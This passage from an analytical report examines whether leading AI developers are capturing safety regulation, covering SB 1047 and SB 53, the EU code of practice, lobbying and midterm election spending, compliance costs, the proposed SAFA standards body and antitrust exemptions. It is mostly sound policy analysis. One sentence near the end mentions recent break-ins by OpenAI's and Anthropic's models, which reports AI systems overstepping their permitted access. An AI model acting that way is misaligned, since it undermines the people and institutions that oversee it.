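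Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits would "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI still opposed it, arguing that Congress should make these rules and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Google, Meta, venture capitalists, some academics and several Democratic members of Congress also opposed it. Supporters included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies.

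Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones could also be dangerous. The veto gave the companies what they wanted, but they had mostly complained in public that the bill was too burdensome, which doesn't match his reasoning very well. They may still have persuaded him in private.

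Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach. Their report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency, whistleblower protection and reporting of dangerous incidents. Wiener used many of their ideas in a new bill, SB 53, which became law that September. SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. It requires developers to publish their safety plans but does not impose a general duty to take reasonable care or require audits. A July version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

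Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. The final law doesn't go that far, but it lets a state office accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's. OpenAI welcomed this. Some technology trade groups opposed the bill to the end.

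OpenAI also sent subpoenas for documents to several nonprofits that had criticised it. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported in October 2025 that more groups had received them than people had realised. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation Encode had sponsored SB 53, said OpenAI had asked for his private communications about the bill. OpenAI said it was trying to find out whether Musk, who was suing it, had funded its critics. Even if that was the reason, the legal costs might deter a small nonprofit from opposing the company.

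### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 but left many details of the rules for general-purpose models to a code of practice. Companies had already tried to influence the Act itself. Experts told Wei and colleagues that the industry had sought a wide exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold, so that fewer models would face the strictest rules. One of the industry's advocates was Cédric O, a former French minister who had joined the AI company Mistral. In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings that senior European Commission members held on AI were with industry.

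Independent experts published three drafts of the code between November 2024 and March 2025, and hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners commented on them. Developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained gave the developers an unfair advantage. Google objected in early 2025 that the code's requirements on copyright and outside testing went beyond the Act, and Meta called the code unworkable.

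The drafts became less demanding in some respects. According to a commentary cited by Birhane and colleagues, each version diluted the code until protections for human rights became optional. But this describes the drafts better than the final text. The final code of July 2025 names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical and biological weapons and similar threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Because they identify these other risks themselves, they have more discretion than a fixed list would give them.

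Google did not get outside testing removed from the final code, which requires companies to use independent evaluators unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. A developer could abuse either exception, but the second also addresses a shortage of evaluators.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral all signed the code. Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The refusal of one of the largest developers suggests that the industry did not fully capture the drafting, but a rule can suit some companies and annoy others. OpenAI asked California to recognise the code, which would have helped the companies that signed it but not Meta, unless Meta had a suitable federal agreement.

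### A ban on state laws and the White House accord

In 2025 much of the AI industry wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them. Anthropic opposed the ban, as did many state officials from both parties and child-safety groups. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws, but the order can't repeal them.

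The industry's failure in Congress shows that concentrated interests can lose when their opponents organise. It also shows that developers do not always act together. A company that wanted strict rules everywhere and one that wanted none could both favour a single federal law, but Anthropic did not accept a ban on state laws without a federal safety standard to replace them.

By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for independent testing before release. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said in an Associated Press story published by the Los Angeles Times that the companies were promising to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators. He said they weren't asking for more oversight from his former agency. Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax".

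On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord. It commits them to internal controls, board oversight and external audits. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), but it has no legal force.

The accord is weaker than the pre-release tests the two companies had publicly requested. Like the arrangement Stosz described, it has each company hire its own auditor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a safety group, had warned two days earlier that the companies' talk of caution would use up the political will for real action. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not endorse a slowdown. He told Trump that there had been too much alarm about AI and that companies could choose to pace themselves.

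Trump had shown little interest in regulation, so without the accord there would probably have been no new federal commitment in September. But the accord could still leave the public less protected if it makes Congress less likely to pass a law in 2027.

### How much companies spend on lobbying

Anthropic first registered to lobby the federal government in 2023. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that it spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year. In the same quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and Nvidia $2.15 million, all company records. Google still regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

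The three filings add up to $5.79 million. The campaign group Project On Government Oversight gives a total of $7.5 million, and Infobae attributes the difference to accounting. Nvidia reports its spending under a definition from tax law, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's definition, so the companies' figures aren't exactly comparable.

Anthropic has spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in 2026. It reported $3.53 million for the first half of the year, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Including the third quarter, the totals are $5.64 million and $3.75 million. If we judged influence by lobbying budgets, Anthropic would look like the bigger threat, even though it is the company best known for supporting regulation.

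In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for advanced models, oversight of AI safety, and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. That protection could improve safety if companies used it to share information about dangerous flaws, but it could reduce competition if they shared plans for releasing models. The filing doesn't specify what protection OpenAI asked for. The amount a company spends on lobbying doesn't show what it wanted, and Exame adds that spending doesn't show that the company got it.

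Anthropic lobbied on children's safety, export controls and data centres' electricity costs. It also had an urgent reason to pay attention to Washington, because in June the government had used export controls to stop the launch of its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate.

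Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First wants stricter rules and has received money from Amodei. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent over $63 million on the midterms by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action and told reporters in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

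Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network, and that Anthropic forbade the nonprofit to spend the company's money on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for a group's other work, the group could spend more of its remaining money on elections.

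The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Other issues and the candidates themselves also affected the vote.

After that victory, Leading the Future lost support from two donors. Brockman had already given it $25 million and planned to give the same again, but withdrew after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway said he would not contribute again. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

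Some of the later spending failed. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 percentage points in 2024. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed.

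Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its success rate is weak evidence of its influence. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) examined 12 competitive races in which AI or cryptocurrency groups spent money. These groups put $74.7 million into losing campaigns and $28.3 million into winning ones. The figures don't show how well the AI groups did on their own, because they also include cryptocurrency groups, the largest of which spent $166 million across the elections.

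A donation may affect politicians even if the candidate loses, because other legislators saw what happened to Bores and may hesitate to write a similar law. But two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and Scott Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future still has an advantage because it is much easier to block a law in Congress than to pass one. A spokesman for the group said any AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate.

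### Which way did the rules move?

The table compares the main proposals with what happened to them. A rule can be stricter than what came before and still weaker than an earlier proposal.

| Proposal | What developers wanted | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licence, 2023 | OpenAI in favour; IBM against a new agency | Congress did not act | No change |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic wanted weaker enforcement, then cautiously approved; OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed | Amended, then vetoed | Weaker |
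| EU code, 2025 | Google and Meta wanted fewer duties; most leading developers signed | More discretion over which risks to assess; outside testing with exceptions | Partly weaker, partly different |
| Ban on state laws, 2025 | OpenAI wanted relief from state rules; Anthropic opposed the ban | Senate rejected it | No change |
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted California to recognise other rules | Disclosure law without audits | Stricter than no law, weaker than SB 1047 |
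| White House accord, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for regulation and independent tests | Voluntary audits | Stricter than nothing, weaker than they had asked for |

Stigler would have expected the leading developers to seek control over entry, and they did not gain it in any of these episodes. Altman's 2023 proposal fits Stigler's theory best, but OpenAI did not keep pressing for it. Most of the influence we can see was used to seek fewer obligations, which is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture and to what the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared. Stigler's theory still helps explain why SB 1047 failed, because a few companies had a lot at stake, while the people the bill might have protected could not know they would benefit.

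Peltzman's model fits SB 53 better. The law gave safety campaigners published safety plans, protected employees who reported dangers, and spared developers SB 1047's broader duties. It also set up a body to plan a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. A politician who wanted support from several groups might well have designed a similar law, but so might one who simply wanted a sensible compromise, so SB 53 is a weak test of the model. The 2026 elections are more informative. As voters became more worried about AI, donors found it harder to buy support for light regulation, which is what Peltzman would predict when an industry's opponents start paying attention.

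There is some evidence for the raising-rivals'-costs account, mainly from the rules companies chose to support. Anthropic already published a safety framework when it endorsed SB 53, so the law probably cost it little, as the former congressional staffer described. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published frameworks too, and the law's main requirements don't apply to small companies, so there were few rivals left to burden. Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 would also have reduced costs for every large developer, which makes little sense if it wanted to raise competitors' costs.

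### Rules that developers want for themselves

Developers can reply that they have asked for rules that would bind them as well as their rivals. Anthropic accepted legal penalties in SB 53 for breaking its own published commitments, and it has paid for campaigning in favour of stricter regulation. Amodei's later proposals would let the government stop Anthropic from training a model. These actions are hard to explain as an attempt to avoid oversight.

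SB 53 is a limited example, however, because a developer can rewrite its safety framework as long as it publishes and explains the change. The law therefore holds the company to promises that it can later weaken. Supporting a modest law may also help a company avoid a stricter one. Anthropic's behaviour over SB 1047 is consistent with that motive, but also with its stated view that the original bill would have punished companies before anyone knew which precautions worked.

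We would learn more if a developer supported a law that could stop it from doing something it badly wanted to do, such as releasing its next model. Anthropic and OpenAI say they would accept such a law. Congress has not voted on one, so neither company has had to choose between supporting a specific bill and protecting its release schedule.

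## Would licensing and evaluation standards shut out rivals?

California's and New York's safety laws are unlikely to shut out many rivals. They mostly require developers to publish plans and report serious incidents, and they exempt small companies. A licensing requirement could harm competition much more, as could a private standard if customers refused to buy from developers that had not met it.

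### Who bears the cost

Getting a licence takes time as well as money. Suppose a regulator takes six months to review a model. An established developer can keep selling its previous model during the review. A newcomer that spends $20 million a month on staff and computing, and has nothing to sell yet, must raise another $120 million. If every review takes equally long, the gap between the leader and its rivals stays the same. But a company four months behind would fall seven months behind if its review took three months longer than the leader's.

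Licensing sometimes delays the leader more than its rivals. In the United States, companies need approval before they can sell high-risk medical devices. The economist Ariel Stern found that the first company with a new kind of device waited about seven months longer for approval than the second. If AI licensing worked the same way, later applicants would benefit from what regulators learned from the leader's application. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be first, perhaps because they could least afford the wait.

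Mandatory audits burden companies with low sales the most. They can also cause delays if only a few organisations are qualified to do them and the largest developers have already booked those auditors. Disclosure costs much less. It may help smaller rivals, because they can copy the safety methods the leaders publish.

Companies can ignore a voluntary standard without legal penalty. The White House accord, for example, commits only the six companies that signed it. But if banks, insurers or government departments began requiring a certificate, a small developer would have to get one to sell to them, and whoever issued the certificates would have much of the power of a licensing agency.

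Some of the leading developers' proposals come close to licensing. The later stage of Demis Hassabis's plan would require a frontier model to pass a test before entering the American market. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in autumn 2026, is milder. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators, provided this did not affect their independence.

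An evaluator would have 72 hours to report a risk that a model would kill or injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The department would then need to convince a federal judge to block the model. This process is much easier on a newcomer than a licence requirement, because the newcomer may release its model unless the government proves the danger. It is also riskier for the public if the evidence is poor.

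The main objection to Anthropic's draft bill was that it did too little. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* objects that the bill would override state laws without replacing them with a very strong federal standard. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that states would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability, and promised to clarify that states could also set standards for evaluators. A single federal rule would also save small developers money, so the bill looks more like an attempt to limit regulation than to burden competitors.

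### Thresholds and costs in current laws

Most frontier safety laws use a computing threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's and New York's laws also depend on the company's revenue.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
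| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same thresholds, after amendments | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, unless the provider shows that the risk is low; no revenue threshold | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, secure the model, report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

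Illinois has also taken up the subject in SB 315. Each additional state adds some fixed cost if its definitions and deadlines differ from the others'.

The New York legislature originally passed a tougher bill, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the amendments that brought it close to California's law.

The American computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the European threshold of 10²⁵. If one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run at the American threshold costs about $140 million, and one at the European threshold costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could therefore cross the European threshold long before it came near the American one.

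Legislators have two reasons to exempt small firms from these standards. The fixed costs of compliance are a heavier burden on small firms, and the most dangerous abilities have usually appeared first in the most expensive models. A university laboratory that fine-tunes a small model probably adds little to the risk of a catastrophe, so requiring it to write a safety framework would waste money.

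There are few published estimates of what these laws cost developers. The fiscal analyses of state bills mostly cover costs to the government. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements for a typical high-risk system, worth €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus up to €7,500 for checking compliance. That estimate covers products such as software for sorting job applications, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of testing a frontier model for biological risks.

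The next table therefore assumes that disclosure costs a developer $1 million a year and a full outside audit costs $10 million. The third row uses the annual recurring revenue of Cohere, a Canadian developer. BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric AI* says it had reportedly reached $240 million.

| Developer's annual revenue | Disclosure, share of revenue | Audit, share of revenue |
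|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (a leading developer) | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| $500 million (just above the American threshold) | 0.2% | 2% |
| $240 million (below the threshold) | 0.4% if it had to comply | 4% if it had to comply |

The company just above the threshold pays a share of its revenue 100 times as large as the leader's, but for disclosure that share is still small. An audit would be a heavier burden, especially if the company made little profit. Even so, the audit would cost only about 7% as much as a single training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the cost of computing is a far higher barrier to entry than either requirement.

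### Rivals near the line

Critics can reasonably reply that the exemptions protect companies the leading developers have no reason to fear. A firm about to take customers from OpenAI or Anthropic will probably have trained a very large model and earned more than $500 million, so it will lose its exemption just as it becomes a serious competitor.

A revenue threshold can also discourage growth. Suppose a developer keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, and compliance costs $10 million a year once sales pass $500 million. At the threshold it makes $100 million. To make as much after paying for compliance, it would need $550 million in sales, so it might put off expanding or sell itself to a larger company. If the law required only disclosure, at $1 million a year, the developer would need only $5 million in extra sales. Legislators could also soften the effect by phasing in the duties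 as revenue grows.

Computing thresholds have a different weakness, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It competed with much more expensive models, but training it took only about a third of the 10²⁵ operations that the EU uses as its threshold. A threshold that misses such a model is good for competition, but it may leave a dangerous model untested. A regulator could instead cover any model that scores highly on tests of dangerous abilities. This would be a better guide to risk, but it would give more power to whoever chose the tests.

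### Open-weight models

The makers of open-weight models may be the leading developers' most important rivals. Customers can run these models without paying the developer, which limits what companies with closed models can charge. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The more recent Mozilla estimate is similar, at just over four months. Both are averages over general tests, and the gap may be wider for particular dangerous abilities.

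Safety is a strong reason to test open models more carefully than closed ones before release. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can change the model or switch it off, but nobody can recall the copies of an open one. Suppose a flaw causes $10 million of expected harm a month. If the developer of a closed model fixes it within a month, the expected harm is at most $10 million. If people keep using a flawed open model for two years, it is $240 million, so a test that would be too expensive for the closed model could be worthwhile for the open one.

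A rule can burden open models more than safety requires. Tom's Hardware reports that Congress has been working on a proposal to require "kill switches" on the most powerful models. A maker of open models could comply if it only had to be able to shut down the copies it runs itself, but a requirement covering every copy would amount to a ban on releasing the weights. A duty to watch for misuse has the same problem, because the developer can't see what people do with a model on their own computers.

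National borders limit what such rules can achieve. Many of the best open models come from Chinese companies. An American licensing law could stop a cloud company from hosting an unlicensed model, but it could hardly stop a criminal from downloading one from a foreign website. The law might mostly restrict American makers of open models and their law-abiding customers.

Open models also complicate any slowdown. If the leading closed developers paused for six months while everyone else carried on, open models could close a gap of three or four months before the pause ended. Open developers might slow down too, since some train their models on the outputs of closed ones, but the leaders could not count on it. They would therefore want a pause to cover open models, both because a dangerous open model would defeat the purpose of waiting and because they would otherwise lose customers. The American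 Conservative, which considers open models perhaps the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, points out that Amodei's September essay did not mention them.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis proposed his testing body in July 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, he expected industry to provide most of its funding because the body would need to hire excellent engineers and buy a lot of computing power. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing a joint body before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September.

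Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the federal government to oversee their proposed AI safety organization. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got involved.

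This account weakens the suspicion that the three companies chose self-regulation to escape oversight. If it is right, companies that disliked new rules did more than those three to remove the government from the plan. The account doesn't show that a body under federal oversight would have treated smaller rivals fairly. It also comes from unnamed people, some of whom probably worked on the plan and had reason to present it favourably.

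By late September the companies had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, define what developers' voluntary commitments require in practice, and set qualifications for auditors. The working group disagreed about whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had too few resources to do the job alone.

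SAFA's power to punish is much less clear. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers. FINRA, their model, can fine or expel a stockbroker because it has the backing of American law, and SAFA would have no such backing. The companies had not announced a launch by December 2026.

Several people the group considered for senior positions have close ties to the field. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was a possible scientific adviser, although SAFA would set the qualifications for organisations like hers. Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was also considered. Both are experts on AI risk, and a body without such people would probably write worse standards. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

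SAFA would also decide which models count as frontier models. Li Jia reports that the group did not expect to include Meta or many makers of open models in the first round of assessments, though it could cover them later if their models became capable enough. They would avoid the cost of assessment at first but might later have to meet standards they had no part in writing, which some people in the industry feared. The rules for membership were still undecided.

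Standards bodies have shut out rivals before. In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. A McDonnell & Miller executive helped run the committee that interpreted an engineering society's boiler code. He helped arrange a letter from the committee's chairman implying that designs like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and his company's salesmen used it to discourage customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law.

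In another case, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring paid for 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote at its 1980 annual meeting against approving plastic pipes. The plastic pipes lost by four votes. Many local governments copied the association's code into law, so the vote kept a competitor out of much of the market. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies could be sued for it.

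These cases make the fears about SAFA plausible, but they don't establish how often standards bodies behave this way. A board with a majority of independent experts, as Hassabis proposed, would be harder to pack than an annual meeting. The boiler case is more worrying for AI because it involved only a few people and one letter. A committee could do similar damage to an open-model developer by describing its safeguards as inadequate, and few customers could check the claim.

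### Amodei's slowdown and the antitrust exemption

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei argued that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that developers coordinate on the pace of development and that governments cooperate internationally. He thought regulation covering every American frontier developer would work best, because it would bind companies that refused to slow down voluntarily. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he also wanted the government to loosen antitrust rules so that companies could work together on safety.

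An example shows why a developer might want to coordinate. Suppose two developers would each earn $100 million if they released their next models now. If only one waited three months to improve its safeguards, it would earn $60 million and its rival $140 million. If both waited, each would earn $110 million, because they could postpone some spending and sell their old models for longer. Each would prefer that both wait, but neither will wait alone. Even if they agreed to wait, either could earn $30 million more by breaking the agreement.

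Suppose a joint delay in releasing new models would cost customers $60 million and earn the companies an extra $20 million between them. If the extra safety work done in that time prevented $100 million of expected harm, society would gain $60 million overall. If the companies did no useful safety work, society would lose $40 million. The companies would earn the extra $20 million in either case, so an outsider would have to check how they had used the time.

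American courts are suspicious of agreements like this under antitrust law, because competitors that agree to release less can push up prices. Claiming that the agreement protects the public may not help. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. A lawyer would be sensible to advise an AI company against signing an agreement for a joint delay.

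AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators had already secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether ordinary antitrust law could handle an agreement to slow down.

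Antitrust officials from both parties were sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

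The officials are probably right about most safety cooperation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, as long as they did not share prices, output or business plans. Similar terms would let developers share a method for breaking through a model's safeguards. But Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, so Amodei's concern about a joint slowdown is reasonable.

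An exemption is only one way to deal with that concern. A company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. A favourable answer would not stop a rival from suing, but it would reduce the risk. If Congress required a delay, companies could comply without any agreement among themselves. That would also solve the problem of broken promises, which an exemption alone would not.

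A broad antitrust exemption might also take away a rival's best protection, the right to sue. Hydrolevel won compensation that way, but if Congress exempted SAFA's decisions, a small developer that lost customers because of an unfair standard might have no similar remedy. A safer exemption would cover only the exchange of specified safety information and temporary delays that a government body had approved, and it would expire unless Congress renewed it.

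### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, made the most detailed case against the leading developers the day after Amodei's essay appeared. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI is risky and needs guardrails, but he objects to what he calls a cartel, in which a few dominant companies would write the rules and decide how fast the technology develops.

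Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three rating agencies for use in its capital rules, without publishing the criteria that others would have to meet. The companies whose bonds they rated paid their fees. Twenty-five years later the Commission still recognised only three agencies, which later gave top ratings to mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis.

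The commission recognised several more agencies in the 1980s and 1990s, but mergers brought the number back to three. The precedent illustrates the risks of evaluators who depend on the companies they judge and of secret rules for becoming an evaluator. It is weaker evidence that leading developers would exclude other developers, because bond issuers did not use the ratings system to keep their competitors from borrowing.

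He also cites a 1985 European exemption from competition law for car manufacturers, who had argued that they should control who sold and serviced their cars because cars were complicated and safety-critical. This case is closer to the charge against AI companies because the manufacturers used a safety argument to limit competition. But the exemption concerned dealers and repair shops rather than rival carmakers.

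Gomez has a commercial interest in the argument. His company, Cohere, sells models that customers can run on their own computers and has released some of its models openly. Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) reports that Cohere has agreed to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha in a deal that values the combined company at about $20 billion. Cohere presents itself as an alternative for governments that don't want to depend on Silicon Valley, so it benefits if they distrust the leading American developers. But Cohere also signed the Paris call, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, and so accepted some independent testing. This fits Gomez's claim that he objects to who writes the rules, not to having them.

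In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. His best argument is that dozens of different state laws could together cost a young company far more than any one of them. The laws in California and New York are poor evidence for this, because their main duties don't apply to companies with revenue below $500 million. Sacks would have a stronger case if other states passed laws with lower thresholds.

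The Open Markets Institute is on the other political side and supports strong regulation and strict antitrust enforcement. Daniel Hanley, who has worked there as a legal analyst, co-wrote a Washington Monthly article on the slowdown, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026). The article calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and suggests ways to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. This criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to safety rules. Nobody outside the companies can check whether they intend the request as a ruse, but the statements from antitrust officials support the view that most safety cooperation needs no exemption.

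Defenders of the leading developers can point out that a cartel would want to keep its rivals' costs high, whereas Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. Altman told a conference in September that people become frightened when they suspect companies will neglect safety to compete, and that developers needed to coordinate to have enough time. The example of the joint delay shows that companies can need to coordinate even when they also stand to profit. The recent break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models make the risk more than speculation, though a slowdown might not have prevented them.

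The best-established facts are that the companies asked for an exemption and planned a standards body without government oversight, and that small firms are exempt from most duties under the American laws. SAFA doesn't exist yet, so the claim that it will exclude rivals is a prediction. The claim that a coordinated slowdown would make AI safer is also a prediction, and the developers have not published a way to test it.

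### Who gains if there is no standard?

Without a standard, careless developers gain because careful ones have to compete with them on price and speed. Makers of open models also stay free to release them, and their customers get cheaper AI.

The leading developers may also do well if cautious customers prefer familiar names, as websites seem to have done after GDPR. A fair and affordable test might help a little-known developer with an unusually safe model, even if larger rivals helped design it.

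Governments can also intervene when there is no standard. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Observer reports that companies and governments rushed to contact Cohere because they suddenly saw the danger of depending on a foreign supplier. A published standard might not have prevented the controls, but it could have specified what Anthropic had to fix and given its customers some idea of when the models would return.

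## Which arrangements limit the harm from capture?

Governments can let AI developers help write safety rules and still limit the damage if the developers try to skew the rules in their favor. Other industries have tried assigning auditors at random, letting a company's own staff certify its products, supervising industry-run bodies and licensing private inspectors. The best of these arrangements help officials check how safe a product is, but very few reveal what safety costs. Others only reduce what a firm gains from influence, as when a regulator adopts a rule that doesn't depend on the firm's claims.

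### Auditors that companies don't choose

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories chose and paid their auditors. The regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their results.

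*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for the new system, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor about $900 from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

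Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. The table gives the approximate results for all the pollutants they measured.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

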